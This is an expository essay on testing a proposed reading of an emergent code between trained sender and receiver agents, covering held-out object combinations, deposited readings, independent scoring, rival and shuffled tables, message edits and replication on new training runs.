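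A reader can recover a message without recovering the whole table. Lin (2024), in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, took every 18-letter passage from six novels and checked whether another passage in the collection could produce the same cipher text. For more than 99 percent of the passages, no other could. But an 18-letter passage leaves at least eight letters of the alphabet unused, so at least 8! = 40,320 keys still fit. Ana's test messages therefore need to include every symbol in every position to test her whole table.

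### 1. Hold out whole combinations

Ana's colleague Ben has to choose the test objects before she starts work. If he picked them at random, he might keep back the solid red circle but let her see the dotted, striped and empty red circles. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, noticed this problem in Kottur's experiment, which tested agents on randomly chosen objects. Agents with one word for "red triangle" and another for "filled red" might describe a new filled red triangle without having a word for any single attribute. Cogswell and colleagues instead withheld every object with a given pair of values, such as every green dotted object.

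Ben has to choose the pairs carefully. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) tested agents on a five-by-five grid of physical properties by withholding five combinations, one from each row and column. This design is sensible for agents but would be a poor test of a reading. If Ben held out only red circles, blue squares, green triangles and purple stars, each colour would always appear with the same shape, so a table that confused the colour position with the shape position could still get every test message right.

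He therefore holds out two shapes for each colour:

- red circles and red squares
- blue squares and blue triangles
- green triangles and green stars
- purple stars and purple circles

Each comes in four fills, so there are 32 test objects. Ana sees only the other 32, so she never sees the symbol for "red" next to the symbol for "circle". If the sender follows a code of this kind without exceptions, a wrong reading can be correct for at most 16 of the 32 test messages.

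The agents themselves train on all 64 objects. When Kottur's agents had a large vocabulary, they were almost perfect in training but got only 25.6 percent of new objects right. If Ana's agents had never seen a red circle, a poor score might mean that the sender had no consistent way to describe one, even if her table was correct.

### 2. Record the reading and its adjustments

Ana deposits her table before she sees any test message. She adds that each symbol has one value, that a reader may not skip a symbol, and that there are no exceptions. Ben keeps the list of test objects.

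Safeguards like this can fail even in a careful study. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) deposited the rules for judging sixty trained systems before training them, and planned to evaluate none until all sixty were finished. But the program evaluated each system as soon as its training ended, so results were visible before a late correction to one of the project's files and before the final verdict. Marincat disclosed this and reported not changing the scientific rules in response to the results. Readers have to take that on trust, which they would not have had to do if the evaluations had waited as planned.

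### 3. Have someone else apply it

Another colleague, Carla, gets the table and the 32 test messages in random order, without the objects. She writes down one object for each message, and Ben compares her answers with his list. She gets 30 right.

The two mistakes are on the striped green triangle and the striped green star. The sender used *pmt* for the triangle and *ptt* for the star, but the table has these meanings the other way round. Ana suggests adding an exception to the table for these two objects. That would raise her score to 32, but she had ruled out exceptions, so the score stays at 30.

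She also has no new objects to test the exception on, because she and Carla have now used all 64. But she can check how the receiver responds. When Ben gives it *pmt* and includes both a green triangle and a green star among the candidates, it picks the star, so the agents lose the round if the target was the triangle. This suggests that the sender has made a mistake, and that the two agents do not share an irregular word.

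The score is strong evidence that Ana's table describes how the sender chooses its messages. It doesn't yet show that the receiver uses them the same way.

### 4. Score rival and shuffled readings

The code is so small that a computer can score every other reading. The wrong ones get an average of 0.5 messages right out of 32, and the best of them gets 18. That one is Ana's table with "triangle" and "star" swapped, and it correctly reads the two messages that hers got wrong. For a larger code, Ben could score a few thousand shuffled tables instead. Another option is to alter the messages rather than the table. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) does this by comparing agents' codes with shuffled and random messages.

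Shuffled tables are easy to beat, so Ben also asks a sceptic to devise a serious rival, as Vonk did for the Isthmian texts. The sceptic proposes that the third symbol shows how dark the object looks, with solid shapes darkest and empty ones lightest. The two readings give the same answer for each of the 64 objects, so the rival also scores 30, and no held-out message in this set could separate them.

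Ben can separate the two readings by showing the sender a new picture, a solid circle in very pale red. If the third symbol gives the fill, it should be *m*, as for other solid shapes. If it gives darkness, it should be *p*, as for empty shapes. The sender uses *m*, which favours Ana's reading. This evidence is weaker than her score of 30, because the sender's training included no object this pale and it might respond unpredictably.

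### 5. Predict the receiver's choice after an edit

Ben now changes one symbol in a message, and Carla uses the table to predict which object the receiver will pick. If he changes *kpm* to *mpm*, for example, the receiver should pick a solid blue circle instead of a red one. Since the sender uses all 64 messages, every edit produces a message that the receiver has seen before.

Two of the real studies include related tests. In one, Kaszyński blanked out one position at a time in messages about a ball's elasticity and friction. Accuracy fell by about 15 percent for the property the position seemed to encode, and by less than 3 percent for the other. The test shows which property a position affects, but not whether a reading gives a particular symbol the right value.

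Marincat's test predicted exact answers. Four stages of a system passed numerical vectors to one another as they worked through an arithmetic problem. In one problem, the system starts with 2. It multiplies by 5 and adds 6, repeats both steps, then multiplies by 3 and adds 12, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The intermediate results are 16 and 1, and the answer is 15. If the experimenter replaces the message for 16 with a message for 3, the later stages should produce 4 and then 7. Marincat audited 18 systems in which each stage could see only its own part of the problem, the question, and the message from the previous stage. A case was eligible only if the system had originally answered it correctly, and all 18 systems gave the predicted answers in every eligible case.

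For Ana's code, Ben makes 40 edits at each position. The receiver's candidates always include the original object and the one Carla predicts. Ben also records which object the receiver picks from the same candidates when the message is unedited.

| Symbol changed | Picks the predicted object after the edit | Picks that object without the edit |
|---|---|---|
| First (colour) | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
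| Second (shape) | 38 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Third (fill) | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Twenty out of 40 is better than the ten a receiver would get by guessing among four candidates. But in all 40 cases, the receiver makes the same choice whether or not Ben changes the third symbol, so it evidently ignores the fill and chooses between the two objects of the right colour and shape in some other way.

This would hardly show in the agents' ordinary scores. With three wrong candidates picked at random, the target is the only object of its colour and shape in 86 percent of rounds. A receiver that guessed among the matching objects in the other rounds would still be right in 93 percent of all rounds.

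Ana's reading therefore fits the sender but not the receiver, and the two need separate tables. The sender's table has all three columns, and the receiver's has only colour and shape. If someone used Ana's table to ask the receiver for a striped object, the request would have no effect.

A simpler test could show that Ana's receiver responds to its messages without showing that it ignores one symbol in three. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) uses a test of this general kind. It checks whether language-model agents' decisions depend on the most frequent symbol in the messages they receive, and for comparison it reassigns whole streams of messages between runs.

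### 6. Repeat on a new training run

Ben trains a second pair of agents from a new random starting point and applies Ana's table to their messages. The table gives the right object for one message out of 64, as expected by chance. This does not count against the table, because it is a reading of the first pair's code.

The result would refute a broader claim that *k* in first position means "red" to any agents trained on this game. To find out whether her method works more generally, Ana has to make a new table for each new pair from 32 objects and test it on the other 32. Cogswell and colleagues likewise repeated their experiment with four random starting points and four ways of dividing the objects, after finding that results varied considerably.

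Ana tries five new pairs. For three of them, Carla gets 29, 31 and 32 test messages right using the new tables. For the other two, a computer search finds no table that fits more than six of the 32 messages Ana worked from, and the best table for each pair gets none of the test messages right. These two pairs still win nearly every round. If a code had no structure of this kind, the best of 82,944 tables would fit five or six of the 32 messages by luck, so the six matches are not evidence of a partly correct reading.

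Real agent codes vary in this way. In one version of Kottur's game, with a large vocabulary, the agents used the symbol pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1) for the same filled red triangle, and gave no attribute its own symbol. Kaszyński trained 80 two-agent systems, and only 43 developed codes in which the positions mainly encoded different properties. Those 43 averaged 79.3 percent on new combinations and the other 37 averaged 75.9 percent, so Ana could not have told from a good score which kind of code she had.

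Ben also repeats the edits for the three pairs whose codes Ana could read. In two of these pairs, changing the third symbol makes the receiver choose a different fill, as predicted, so the receiver in the original pair was not typical of all the agents. If Ben wants every receiver to use the fill, he can train them with wrong candidates that often have the target's colour and shape.

Ana can now claim to have read four of the six senders' codes. The computer has tried all 82,944 possible readings of the kind she was looking for, so she can also rule out any such reading of the other two codes.
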